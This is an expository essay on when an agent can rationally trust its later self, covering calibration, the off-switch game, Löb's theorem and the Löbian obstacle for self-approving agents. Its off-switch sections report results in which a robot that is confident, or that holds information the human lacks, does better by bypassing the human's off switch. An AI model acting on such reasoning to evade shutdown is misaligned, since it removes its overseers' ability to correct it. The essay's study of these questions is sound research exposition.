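
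Their theorem is that an agent totally trusts an expert if and only if, in every decision problem, it expects the expert's choice to be at least as good as any option it could pick itself. An example shows why total trust is necessary. Suppose the expert is the agent's later self, and total trust fails because the agent expects an investment to be worth only $3 when the later self values it at $5 or more. If the later self must choose between the investment and a fixed payment slightly under $5, it will take the investment whenever its estimate is $5 or more. The agent would rather it took the payment in those cases, so it would prefer not to leave the decision to its later self. Proving the converse, that total trust is sufficient, takes more work. The proof turns a bad choice by the expert into a quantity on which the agent and the expert disagree.

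Dorst and colleagues give a small example of a modest expert that fits the register task. The agent again thinks that the required product is equally likely to be 12 or 15. If it is 12, the later self will be 90% confident that it is 12. If it is 15, the later self will be 80% confident that it is 15. This violates reflection, because the agent knows that its later self will be 90% confident in 12 only if 12 is correct. Supposing that this happens should make the agent 100% confident, not 90%. (The later self must be unsure of its own level of confidence, or it could draw the same inference.)

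Even so, the agent totally trusts this later self, whose opinion leans towards the truth in both cases. How much survival is worth depends on what a wrong pair costs:

| Loss for a wrong pair | Confidence needed to write | What the later self does | Value of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | 75% | Writes the right pair in both cases | $20 |
| $100 | 83% | Writes the right pair only if the product is 12 | $10 |
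| $1,000 | 98% | Writes nothing | $0 |

Choosing now is worth $0 in every row, because a coin toss between two pairs isn't good enough to act on. The later self never does worse, but at the original stakes it also gets $0, because it isn't confident enough to act on an opinion that would have been right.

A different later self might be 80% confident that the product is 15 when it is 12, and 80% confident that it is 12 when it is 15. With a loss of $60, it would write the wrong pair every time. Some philosophers have proposed a weaker rule, New Reflection, to accommodate modest experts. It says that an agent who supposes that the expert has certain opinions should adopt the opinions the expert would have after learning that it holds them. Dorst and colleagues show that an agent can satisfy New Reflection even towards an expert whose opinions always favour the wrong answer, whereas total trust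 rules out such an expert. This later self could work out the correct product if it learned how confident it was, but it won't learn this before it writes.

Total trust is a natural standard for trusting a later self, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for survival to be worth having. It isn't necessary because the agent may care about only one decision. A later self that is bad at investing can still be worth keeping for its arithmetic. It isn't sufficient because total trust only concerns how the later self's choice compares with the options it will still have. If stopping today would bring in a colleague who earns $20, and that colleague won't be available tomorrow, even a totally trusted later self may be worth less than stopping.

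### Doubting one's judgement now

An agent can also doubt the judgement it is currently using, which is harder to describe coherently. Sherrilyn Roush, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt*, discusses a pilot who calculates that she has enough fuel to reach a more distant airport. She then notices that she is at 10,500 feet, where a lack of oxygen can impair people's reasoning without their realising it. It seems she should become less confident in her calculation, even if it is correct.

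The reflection principle can't represent her doubt if it applies to her credence at a single time. It would then require her to be 99% confident of a claim on the supposition that she is now 99% confident of it. If her credences obey the laws of probability and she knows exactly what they are, she can't violate this rule, because the supposition adds nothing to what she already knows. So she can't coherently regard her own 99% as too high in this sense.

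Roush's solution is to compare a credence with an objective probability. An agent's calibration curve gives, for each level of confidence x, the objective probability y that a claim is true when the agent is x confident of it. Such curves can be estimated from evidence, and psychologists find that highly confident people tend to be overconfident. Roush's rule, Cal, says what to do with this information:

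P(q | P(q) = x and PR(q | P(q) = x) = y) = y

If an agent is x confident of q, and learns that when it is x confident of q the objective probability of q is y, it should become y confident of q. Roush derives this rule from the widely held principle that an agent's confidence in a claim should match the claim's objective probability when that is known.

If the agent is 99% confident in a pair but learns that it is right only 90% of the time when it feels this confident, it should lower its confidence to 90%, which changes the value of writing the pair from $9.80 to −$82. If it is instead 95% confident and learns that it is right 99% of the time in such cases, it should write a pair that it would otherwise have left alone. Rational self-doubt therefore means adjusting for known errors in either direction, and an agent that becomes more timid whenever it considers that it might be wrong may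 be making another error.

Evidence about whether a judgement is reliable has to come from somewhere other than that judgement. Roush describes a doctor, already warned that he is unreliable, who reviews his past diagnoses by asking how confident he was in each. He has an excellent record by that test, but he has only compared his judgement with itself. The register agent would need to see how much money its earlier pairs had earned. It would still use its own reasoning to read the figures and estimate the curve. Roush notes that to raise and settle any doubt about their own rationality, people have to treat some part of it as beyond doubt for the time being.

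### Letting someone else decide

An agent that doubts its own estimate can ask somebody to check it, and may do well to let that person decide whether it keeps running. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study a robot that aims to maximise a human's utility but is unsure what the human wants. The robot is considering one action, whose utility U for the human is unknown. It can take the action without asking, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

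Suppose the robot wants to write a pair and is 99% confident that the pair is right. Writing it immediately is worth $9.80. If the human knows the answer and always decides correctly, waiting is worth 0.99 × $20 = $19.80, because the human will prevent the $1,000 loss. At 95% confidence, acting is worth −$31, switching off is worth $0 and waiting is worth $19. In both cases the robot does best to leave the off switch working and let the human choose.

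Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is rational and knows U, the value of the robot's proposed action, then waiting for the human's decision is never worse than the robot's other options. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The reasoning is the same as in Good's theorem, because the human's decision is free evidence about U. The robot gains nothing from a switch that lightning might trip at random, since lightning is no more likely to strike when the action is bad.

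People make mistakes, however, so suppose the human decides wrongly with probability ε, whether the pair is right or wrong. At 99% confidence, waiting is worth 19.80 − 29.80ε, so the robot should wait if the human errs less than about 34% of the time. At 99.99% confidence, it should wait only if the human errs less than 0.5% of the time. A robot that is certain of U, and thinks the action good, has no reason to wait for anyone who might wrongly refuse. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off.

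The paper also gives a formula for the case where the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Let π(U) be the probability that the human allows the action, and π′(U) the rate at which this probability rises with U. The advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative is

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

where C is the event that the human overrules what the robot would have done on its own. The first term is large when the robot is very uncertain and the human's choices depend strongly on whether the action is good. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the human overruled it at random.

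So the robot's self-doubt matters only relative to its doubt about the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that exaggerating the robot's uncertainty, which designers might do to make it always defer, makes it less useful. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), in which the robot learns about the human's preferences from signals, also finds that a robot dealing with an imperfectly rational human will leave its off switch alone only if the robot is uncertain.

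The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, a human wants to delete some files and knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The AI assistant doesn't know this, but it does know whether the deletion code is of the old or the modern type, which the human can't see. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

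| | Old code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human's best policy is to allow the code on version 2.0 and refuse it on version 1.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs old code immediately and waits when the code is modern, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The best joint policy has the assistant bypass the off switch half the time, even though the human is perfectly rational and shares the assistant's goal.

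Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if its information adds nothing to what the human knows. The results are less intuitive between that case and its opposite, where giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. In the file example, the human knows only the version and the assistant knows only the code, so neither has good reason to leave every decision to the other.

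## What does Löb's theorem stop a reasoner from believing about itself?

An expected utility maximiser can put a number on its trust in its later self, such as 99%. A proof-based agent has no such numbers. For it, believing that its reasoning leads to truth means accepting the soundness schema, Prov(φ) → φ, for its own theory. Löb's theorem shows how little of the schema it can have:

If a theory at least as strong as PA proves Prov(φ) → φ, then it already proves φ.

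Prov here means provability in that same theory. So the agent can prove "if φ is provable, then φ" only if it can prove φ itself. If its theory is consistent, the agent can't prove this conditional for any statement it can't prove, including every statement the theory refutes.

The theorem grew out of a question the logician Leon Henkin asked in 1952. Gödel had constructed a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability, and shown that PA can't prove it if PA is consistent. Henkin asked about a sentence H that is equivalent to its own *provability*. H is true if PA proves it and false if PA doesn't, and it isn't obvious which is the case. Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, showed that PA proves H. Since H is equivalent to Prov(H), PA proves Prov(H) → H, and by the theorem it proves H. Löb's first draft dealt only with Henkin's sentence, and a referee suggested the general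 version.

### An argument for Santa Claus

The idea behind the proof is easiest to see in a paradox. Consider the sentence:

"If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists."

Suppose the sentence is true. Then Santa Claus exists if the sentence is true, and we are supposing that it is, so he exists. This conclusion depends on the supposition, so we have proved only that if the sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists. This conditional is the sentence itself, so the sentence is true, and therefore Santa Claus exists.

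The same argument would prove any other statement. Löb included a general version in his paper, also at the referee's suggestion, and pointed out that it doesn't use the word "not". It is usually called Curry's paradox, after the logician Haskell Curry.

PA can't express this sentence, because it has no truth predicate, but it can express provability. Imagine a theory that covers Santa Claus as well as numbers, and let L be the sentence:

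"If this sentence is provable, then Santa Claus exists."

If L is provable, the theory also proves that L is provable, because checking a proof is a finite calculation. Together with L, this gives a proof that Santa Claus exists.

The argument can't go further here, because L requires Santa Claus to exist, and all we have is a proof that he does. But an agent that accepts "if I can prove that Santa Claus exists, then he exists" can conclude that if L is provable, then Santa Claus exists. That is L itself, so the agent has proved L. L is therefore provable, and Santa Claus exists.

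### The full proof

The proof in arithmetic needs three facts about provability, which logicians call the derivability conditions. Löb adapted them from a more complicated set that David Hilbert and Paul Bernays published in 1939. For any theory T at least as strong as PA, and any sentences φ and ψ:

- *Checking*: if T proves φ, then T proves Prov(φ), because it can check the proof.
- *Joining*: T proves Prov(φ → ψ) → (Prov(φ) → Prov(ψ)). Given a proof of φ → ψ and a proof of φ, one can put them end to end and add ψ as a last line.
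- *Internal checking*: T proves Prov(φ) → Prov(Prov(φ)). Verifying a proof is itself a matter of arithmetic, so T can prove that the verification succeeds whenever a proof exists.

None of these is the formula φ → Prov(φ), which is false whenever φ is a truth that T can't prove.

The proof also needs a sentence that refers to itself, and arithmetic has no phrase for "this sentence". Löb builds one with a function, sub(a, b), which gives the code number of the formula made by replacing the variable in the formula with code a by the number b. Let k be the code of the formula Prov(sub(x, x)) → φ. Replacing x by k gives the sentence Prov(sub(k, k)) → φ, which we call L. By the definition of sub, the code of L is sub(k, k), so L refers to its own code. T therefore proves L ↔ (Prov(L) → φ).

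Suppose, then, that T proves Prov(φ) → φ. It follows that T proves each of these lines:

1. L → (Prov(L) → φ). This is one half of the equivalence for L.
2. Prov(L → (Prov(L) → φ)). T has proved line 1, so by checking it proves that line 1 is provable.
3. Prov(L) → Prov(Prov(L) → φ). This follows from line 2 by joining.
4. Prov(L) → (Prov(Prov(L)) → Prov(φ)). Joining again splits up the right-hand side of line 3.
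5. Prov(L) → Prov(Prov(L)). This is internal checking.
6. Prov(L) → Prov(φ). Line 5 supplies the extra premise that line 4 asks for.
7. Prov(φ) → φ. This is the assumption.
8. Prov(L) → φ. This chains lines 6 and 7 together.
9. L. Line 8 is the right-hand side of the equivalence for L.
10. Prov(L). T has proved L, so by checking it proves Prov(L).
11. φ. This follows from lines 8 and 10.

Lines 1 to 6 hold for every φ, true or false. Only line 7 uses the assumption, and it plays the same role as the step an agent needs to prove that Santa Claus exists.

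Arbital's *Löb's theorem* notes that the proof works for any predicate that meets the derivability conditions. Replacing "provable" with another word therefore doesn't avoid the theorem if the new predicate also meets them. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* makes the same point about knowledge, since the theorem applies if the logic of knowing satisfies the relevant conditions.

### Consistency as a special case

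Let φ be 0 = 1. The corresponding instance of the soundness schema is Prov(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. Since T proves that 0 and 1 are different, this instance is equivalent to ¬Prov(0 = 1), which means T is consistent. If T proves this instance, then by Löb's theorem T also proves 0 = 1, and T is inconsistent. So no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which he announced in 1931 and reached by a different argument.

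Conversely, Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's. Suppose T proves Prov(φ) → φ, and add ¬φ to T as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves ¬Prov(φ), which means that T doesn't prove φ. But if T doesn't prove φ, adding ¬φ can't cause a contradiction, so the enlarged theory proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it must then be inconsistent, which is possible only if T proves φ.

A consistent proof-based agent can't prove even its own consistency, though it can learn about this limitation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* explains that PA proves a formal version of Löb's theorem about its own provability predicate, and also proves that if PA is consistent, then PA can't prove that it is.

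Other instances of the schema can look just as harmless. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture. Someone who doesn't know whether the conjecture is true may still want to claim that if it is provable, then it is true. But if their proof system could prove this claim, it could also prove the Riemann hypothesis. The system would then be unsound if the hypothesis is false.

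### What the agent can still believe

In the register task, the agent would like to believe, before doing any sums, that any pair its theory proves correct really is correct. For 2 and 6 it can prove this, because it can prove that the pair is correct. For 5 and 5, the claim is "if my theory proves that 5 and 5 are correct, then they are". This is true of any consistent theory, since such a theory never proves that 5 + 5 = 8. But by Löb's theorem, the agent can't prove the claim unless its theory is inconsistent. So to find out which of these claims it can accept, the agent has to do the sums, and once it has done them it no longer needs the claims. (This is awkward for an agent that wants to leave the sums to its later self.)

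The agent therefore accepts every proof it sees, but not the general claim that whatever it proves is true. It can still believe quite a lot.

A reasoner can prove that a theory weaker than its own is sound. Set theory, for example, proves that everything PA proves is true. Adding PA's soundness schema to PA as new axioms has a similar effect. *Predicativity through transfinite reflection* (2014) notes that adding such a schema to a consistent theory always makes it strictly stronger. A reasoner that uses the stronger theory can vouch for PA, but the stronger theory can't prove its own soundness schema either.

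PA can even prove a great deal about its own reliability. It has infinitely many axioms, because each property that a formula can express has its own induction axiom. For any finite set of these axioms, PA proves that the set is consistent, and it proves each instance of the soundness schema for that set. *A Uniform Characterization of Σ1-Reflection over the Fragments of Peano Arithmetic* (2015) explains some of these results using fragments of PA that allow induction only for formulas up to a certain complexity. Each fragment has a corresponding function that grows very fast. If that function has a value for every input, the fragment never proves a false claim that a number with some mechanically checkable property exists. PA can prove separately for each of these functions that it has a value for every input.

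PA can't prove its own consistency, even though it proves each finite collection of its axioms consistent. Every proof is finite and so uses only finitely many axioms, which lets us conclude that no proof in PA ends in a contradiction. This conclusion can't be proved in PA because it requires a single proof that covers every finite collection at once. PA proves that the first 10 axioms are consistent, and the first 11, and so on for any number, but it doesn't prove that this holds for *all* numbers.

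### From every instance to the general claim

Goodstein sequences show the same gap in a problem about whole numbers. To make one, write a number in base 2, with any exponents in base 2 as well. Replace every 2 by a 3 and subtract 1. Then write the result in base 3 in the same way, replace every 3 by a 4 and subtract 1, and keep going, stopping if you reach 0.

If the sequence starts at 3, which is 2 + 1, the next number is 3 + 1 − 1 = 3, and the whole sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. If it starts at 4, which is 2², the next number is 3³ − 1 = 26. This is 2·3² + 2·3 + 2, so the number after it is 2·4² + 2·4 + 2 − 1 = 41, followed by 60 and 83. This sequence also eventually reaches 0, but the number of steps it takes has more than 121 million digits.

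Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence reaches 0. His argument uses ordinals, which extend the whole numbers to infinite ones, beginning with ω. Replacing the base with ω at each step turns 4 into ω^ω, 26 into 2ω² + 2ω + 2 and 41 into 2ω² + 2ω + 1 (ignoring a convention about the order of multiplication). Changing the base doesn't change the ordinal, but subtracting 1 makes it smaller. A sequence of ordinals can't decrease forever, so the original sequence must reach 0.

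For each starting number, PA proves that the sequence reaches 0, if only by writing out the whole sequence, which is finite but hopelessly long even for 4. Yet PA can't prove that *every* sequence reaches 0. *Goodstein revisited* (2014) derives this by showing, inside PA, that the general statement would rule out a certain kind of endless descent through the ordinals. Gerhard Gentzen showed in the 1930s that if there is no such descent, PA is consistent. So if PA proved the general statement, it would also prove its own consistency.

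PA comes close to proving that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0. A systematic recipe, much shorter than writing out each sequence, turns any starting number into a proof that its sequence ends, and PA can prove that the recipe always works. An agent reasoning in PA can therefore prove "for every starting number, my theory proves that the sequence reaches 0". It lacks only the step from "provable" to "true". *Some reflections on the relationship between logical incompleteness and concrete incompleteness* (2024) reports an exact equivalence for a broader family of Goodstein sequences, in which the base can grow faster than one at a time. Over PA, the statement that all of these end, which PA cannot prove, is equivalent to a limited form of trust in PA's proofs, namely that PA never proves a false claim that a number with some mechanically checkable property exists.

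Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether a better choice of theory could avoid this problem. Such a theory would have to prove "every n has property A" whenever it proves "for every n, it is provable that n has property A". Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* shows that no consistent theory containing PA can always do this if it is recursively axiomatised, meaning that a mechanical procedure can generate its axioms.

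His argument uses an idea that Solomon Feferman published in 1962. Let S be a theory of this kind, and let A(n) be the claim that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in S. Reasoning inside S, take any number n. If n doesn't code a proof of 0 = 1, then a finite calculation confirms this, so S proves A(n). If n does code a proof of 0 = 1, then S is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). S has therefore proved that every instance of A is provable. If S could infer from this that A(n) holds for every n, it would prove that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1. S would then have proved its own consistency, which is impossible by Gödel's second theorem.

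What goes wrong is that a statement can be provable for a bad reason. If some n did code a proof of 0 = 1, then A(n) would be provable and false, and S can't exclude this possibility. (The converse inference is fine. If S proves the general claim, it proves every instance.)

Arbital's *Proof of Löb's theorem* uses nonstandard numbers to explain why PA can't exclude a proof of a false sentence, even though no such proof exists. PA's axioms are true of the ordinary whole numbers, but also of larger structures that contain extra, nonstandard numbers, each greater than every ordinary one. Prov(φ) only requires that *some* number codes a proof of φ. In one of these larger structures, that number might be nonstandard and code a "proof" with infinitely many steps, whose conclusion need not be true. PA has no axiom that rules out these numbers, so it can't always infer φ from Prov(φ).

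### Two misreadings

A reasoner of this kind can be reliable even though it can't prove its own soundness, although people sometimes take Löb's theorem to show otherwise. PA is sound, so every instance of its soundness schema is true, including the ones it can't prove. If a reasoner can prove the whole schema for its own theory, then by Löb's theorem it can prove everything, including 0 = 1. An agent that found a proof of its own soundness would therefore have discovered that its theory is inconsistent.

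The lack of such a proof isn't a good sign either. We can add to PA the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. By Gödel's second theorem, the resulting theory is consistent if PA is, but it proves Prov(0 = 1) of itself. An agent that reasoned in this theory would wrongly believe that it could prove a contradiction. Neither this agent nor one that reasons in PA can prove its own soundness, so the lack of a proof is no evidence about which of them to rely on.

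An agent can still use its own rules, and the other misreading of the theorem is that it forbids this. If the agent has proved φ and φ → ψ, it may conclude ψ without first showing that this way of arguing is reliable. If it had to show that first, it could never begin, because showing it would also require using a rule.

An agent that reasons in PA could follow the rule "once you have proved Prov(φ), conclude φ" without proving anything new, because PA is sound and so proves Prov(φ) only when φ has a proof. The implication Prov(φ) → φ is more dangerous because the agent can use it while merely supposing that φ is provable. The argument for Santa Claus depends on applying the implication under the supposition that L is provable, before anyone has proved L. The rule doesn't allow this step because it applies only after the agent has proved Prov(L).

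## Why can't an agent that acts only on proofs approve its own future actions?

The agent in the register task has to decide whether to stay on and leave the registers to its later self. Suppose it stays on only if it can prove that this will turn out at least as well as switching off, which earns $0. Its later self will run the same program and will write a pair only after proving that the pair is right. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff showed in 2013 that the obvious argument for approving an equally careful successor fails, and they called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

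### The step that needs soundness

Let T be the theory in which both the agent and its later self reason, and write Right(x, y) for "x + y = 8 and x × y = 12". The agent can read its later self's program and see that it writes nothing until it has checked a proof. So the agent can prove:

(1) For all x and y, if my later self writes x and y, then T proves Right(x, y).

A right pair earns $20 and untouched registers earn $0, so only a wrong pair could make staying on worse than switching off. The agent therefore wants to prove:

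(2) For all x and y, if my later self writes x and y, then Right(x, y).

To get from (1) to (2), it needs a third statement:

(3) For all x and y, if T proves Right(x, y), then Right(x, y).

This is T's soundness schema, applied to claims about pairs. By Löb's theorem, a consistent agent can't prove (3) even for 5 and 5, so its reasoning stops at (1) and it switches itself off.

Doing the sums first doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose the agent works out today that 2 and 6 are the only right numbers. It still has to show that its later self won't write 5 and 5, which the later self would do if it found a proof that they were right. T proves that 5 and 5 are wrong, so it can also prove that they are right only if it is inconsistent. To rule out such a proof, the agent would have to prove that T is consistent, which Gödel's second theorem prevents. The agent therefore can't prove from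 its own rules that its later self will avoid a wrong answer, even though it knows the right one and knows that its later self follows the same rules.

### An agent that only its designers can approve

The obstacle also arises for agents whose goal isn't simply met or missed. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) derives it for an agent that compares expected utilities and has probabilities for what it will observe next. For every observation, the agent has a default action, such as leaving the registers alone. It also has a suggester, a clever but not fully trusted component that can propose a different action along with a proof that this action's expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The agent checks the proof and takes the proposed action if the proof is valid, or the default if it isn't.

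The designers can easily conclude that this agent never does worse than the default in expected utility. Either the agent takes the default action or it has a proof in T that its action is at least as good, and the designers believe that what T proves is true.

Now suppose the suggester proposes an action that will leave the agent running a program of the same design at the next step. To repeat its designers' argument, the agent can read the new program and prove that it will always either take the default action or have a proof that its choice is at least as good. But the argument's last premise is that whatever T proves is true, and T can't prove that. Fallenstein and Soares point out that if it could, the agent could use Löb's theorem to prove that every possible action is at least as good as the default, which would make the default the worst policy available. In the register task, writing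 5 and 5 would count as no worse than doing nothing.

An agent can't avoid the problem by refusing to modify itself. Fallenstein and Soares treat leaving the program unchanged as another choice with consequences, and the agent needs a proof about those consequences too. So the obstacle affects even an agent that only wants to keep existing as it is.

Fallenstein and Soares defend studying agents that demand proof about their own future. They concede that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but argue that it is a natural tool for reasoning about programs, and that an agent wanting very high confidence in some property of its future program would probably use it. This seems right for a property like "never writes without checking a proof". It is less convincing for "does at least as well as doing nothing", which depends on the world as well as on the program.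 Their derivation has to assume that the agent can already prove the relevant facts about its environment.

### A chain that runs out

A reasoner can prove the soundness of a theory weaker than its own, so the agent could approve a later self that believes slightly less than it does. Fallenstein (2012), in *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*, shows how far this goes with a game. The player starts with a score of 1. In each round an opponent presents a computer program, and the player has three options:

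- take the winnings and end the game;
- self-destruct and lose everything;
- double the score, and let the program make the choice in the next round.

The opponent will make the player self-destruct if he can, so doubling is safe only if the program on offer never self-destructs, never hands over to a program that does, and so on.

Let PA(0) be Peano arithmetic, and let PA(n + 1) be PA(n) with PA(n)'s soundness schema added as new axioms. The player AI(n) doubles if it finds a proof in PA(n) that the program on offer is safe, and otherwise takes its winnings. Suppose AI(7) is playing and the opponent offers AI(6). AI(7) can reason that AI(6) will double only on programs that PA(6) proves safe. By the axioms of PA(7), whatever PA(6) proves is true, so those programs are safe. AI(6) is therefore safe too, so AI(7) doubles.

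If the opponent offers AI(7) a copy of itself, the same reasoning would require a proof that PA(7) is sound, which PA(7) can't provide. AI(7) therefore takes its winnings, although the copy is just as safe as AI(6). If the opponent instead offers AI(6), then AI(5), and so on down to AI(0), the score doubles seven times and reaches 128. AI(0) uses the weakest theory in the series, so it can't approve another program of this kind.

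In the register task, an agent that reasons in PA(7) could stay on for seven more days if it adopted a weaker theory each morning. To last a year, it would have to start at PA(365). Each later self could also answer slightly fewer questions than the one before, since PA(7) proves that PA(6) is consistent and PA(6) doesn't. Fallenstein and Soares, who describe the same kind of chain built on set theory, don't find this a satisfactory solution.

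The agent could start higher still by numbering theories with ordinals. Let PA(ω) contain all the axioms of PA(0), PA(1), PA(2) and so on. For every whole number n, it includes PA(n + 1), so it proves that PA(n) is sound. An agent that reasons in PA(ω) can therefore approve a successor at any finite level, such as PA(1,000,000). Adding the soundness schema of PA(ω) gives PA(ω + 1), which lets an agent approve a successor that reasons in PA(ω). The series continues through larger ordinals.

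However, each successor must have a smaller ordinal than its predecessor, and a sequence of ordinals can't decrease forever, so every such chain is finite. An agent that starts from PA(ω) can choose how long the chain will be, but its first successor must use PA(n) for some finite n, and at most n more successors can follow.

### Three requirements at once

The agent could avoid the obstacle by giving up any one of three requirements. One is the Vingean principle, under which the agent can't predict exactly what its later self will do. If the agent could run the later self's whole program in advance, it might see the program write 2 and 6. The agent could confirm this in T by a finite calculation, which would give it the proof it needs without appealing to soundness.

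Yudkowsky, in the discussion under *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*, agrees that a parent can trust a child whose every relevant action it has worked out beforehand, but objects that such a child can't be smarter than its parent. A parent that checks possibilities one at a time can only approve a child that faces no more possibilities than the parent can check. With 20 sensors that each read yes or no, a child has about a million possible inputs, and with 40 it has about a trillion. Yudkowsky therefore requires the parent's proof to mention the child's actions and sensor readings only inside general statements. The agent may reason about "whatever pair my later self writes", but may not go through the pairs one by one.

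Another requirement is tiling, which means that a property persists because the agent that has it wants its later selves to have it too. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky's 2013 announcement of his report with Herreshoff, describes tiling agents as ones that will approve the construction of very similar agents, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats. An agent that doesn't insist on tiling can settle for the finite chain of weaker theories. In the register task it can do better by leaving the work to a simple calculator that adds and multiplies each pair and writes the first one that gives 8 and 12. PA proves that the ordinary methods of addition and multiplication are correct, so the agent can prove that the calculator will never write a wrong pair. But the calculator can't answer questions that a fixed calculation doesn't settle, and for those the agent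 would want a successor that can look for proofs.

The remaining requirement, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call naturalistic, is that the agent apply the same rule to changes in itself as to changes in the rest of the world. Without it, the agent could have a special rule for its own continuation. In the doubling game, a program can use its time to search for a proof that the program on offer is equivalent to itself. If it finds one, it doubles; otherwise it takes its winnings. This program is safe because it never self-destructs and hands over only to programs that behave as it does. It will accept itself round after round, and it also satisfies the Vingean principle. One contributor to the discussion describes a version in which early programs don't have time to work out what later ones will do, and the special rule still succeeds.

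Yudkowsky objects that the special treatment applies only inside the program. An agent with such a rule could run itself forever but couldn't approve building an identical copy of itself out of transistors, because that would be an ordinary action and need an ordinary proof. It would trust the physical processes inside it by one standard and those outside it by another, with no good reason for the difference.

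This objection is weaker for an agent that only wants to stay on, since it may not care about building copies. But the special rule doesn't help it decide whether staying on is worthwhile. In the register task, the rule would be something like "stay on if tomorrow's program is the same as today's". An agent that follows it stays on without having shown that its later self will do any good.

### Letting the agent act on less

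A designer could let the agent act on something weaker than a proof instead of changing what it believes. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* examines this option for an agent M, which may perform a certain action once it has proved a sentence A in a system S. Weaver describes four situations, most of them adapted from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, in which M ought to be able to act but can't.

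If an assistant that uses the same system reports a proof of A, M can't act on that report. It also can't act on its own proof that a proof of A exists, which matters most when the proof of A would be too long to write out.

Weaver shows that both failures disappear under a looser rule, which lets M perform an action when it has proved either A or Prov(A). The looser rule doesn't remove the other two. Suppose that M needs a general claim, "for every n, A(n)", and has proved only that each case is provable. The rule would let M act if it had proved that the general claim itself is provable, but M hasn't proved this, and no consistent theory of this kind can always derive it from the provability of each case.

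In the last situation, which Weaver credits to Cameron Freer, M has proved this sentence:

A, or A is provable.

M would be entitled to act in either case, under its original permission if A is true and under the looser rule if A is provable. But M has proved neither A nor Prov(A). To infer A from "A or Prov(A)", it would have to prove that Prov(A) implies A, and by Löb's theorem it can do that only if it can already prove A. Extending the rule to accept "it is provable that A is provable", and so on, doesn't help either.

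The difficulty disappears when A is a simple claim such as "2 + 6 = 8", which a finite calculation would confirm if it were true. S then proves that if A is true, A is provable, so both halves lead to Prov(A) and the looser rule lets M act. The difficulty remains for sentences that may be true without being provable, such as claims about all numbers.

| What M has established | Can it act under the looser rule? |
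|---|---|
| Its assistant has proved A | Yes |
| A has a proof, though it may be too long to write out | Yes |
| Each case of a general claim is provable | No |
| A, or A is provable | No |

A more drastic rule would have M ignore the word "provable" wherever it occurs, so that "A, or A is provable" becomes "A, or A", which is enough to act on. Weaver rejects this rule because it can turn a truth into a falsehood. By Gödel's second theorem, PA proves that if PA's consistency is provable in PA, then 0 = 1 is provable in PA. With both mentions of provability removed, this becomes "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which means that PA is inconsistent.

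### Permission to act later

Neither of the two cures carries over to the register task. When M receives a report from its assistant, it has to accept one particular conclusion, but an agent that leaves a task to its later self has to accept in advance every conclusion that self might reach. Weaver regards this as the harder problem and suggests avoiding it by allowing the second agent only to prove theorems. The first agent would then receive a report on each theorem and could act on it under the looser rule. This is sensible for an assistant, or for a machine that rewrites only part of its own program, but it doesn't help an agent deciding whether to survive, because tomorrow only the later self will be there to write the numbers.

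Another way to relax the rule is to let the agent take any action that it can prove good *on the assumption that its theory is consistent*. The forum discussion *AI reflection problem* considers this idea, and it works for one step. T can refute any wrong pair by calculation, so T would be inconsistent if it also proved that the pair was right. Assuming that T is consistent, whatever it proves about a pair is therefore true. This lets the agent approve a later self that writes a pair only after proving in T that the pair is right.

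But that later self follows a different rule from the agent's own. The agent acts on what it can prove in T⁺, the stronger theory made up of T plus the assumption that T is consistent. To approve a later self that acts on proofs in T⁺, the agent would have to prove in T⁺ that T⁺ is consistent, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. The relaxed rule therefore only moves the problem one step up, from T to T⁺. A contributor to the discussion observes that the agent can pass on its method of proving theorems but not the rule that allowed it to do so.

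### Quit, continue or explode

Another model bears more directly on survival. It has an endless sequence of agents, numbered from 0, and each makes one choice. Agent n's payoffs are as follows.

| Choice | Payoff to agent n |
|---|---|
| Quit | 0 |
| Explode | −10 |
| Continue | 2⁻ⁿ, plus whatever agent n + 1 gets |

Quitting is like switching oneself off, and continuing is like leaving the rest to a later self. If every agent continues, agent 0 gets 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. If agent 0 continues and agent 1 explodes, agent 0 gets 1 − 10 = −9. A later explosion would still leave agent 0 with a loss, because it can't collect more than 2 before then. If no successor will explode, continuing is better than quitting, because it is worth at least 2⁻ⁿ to agent n.

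All the agents reason in PA. Each has a finite list of claims of the form "this choice is worth at least u", arranged from the highest u to the lowest. It goes down the list and makes the first choice for which PA proves the claim. If PA proves none of them, it makes a default choice, which we can take to be quitting. (The model lets an agent tell whether a proof exists, which no real program can always do.)

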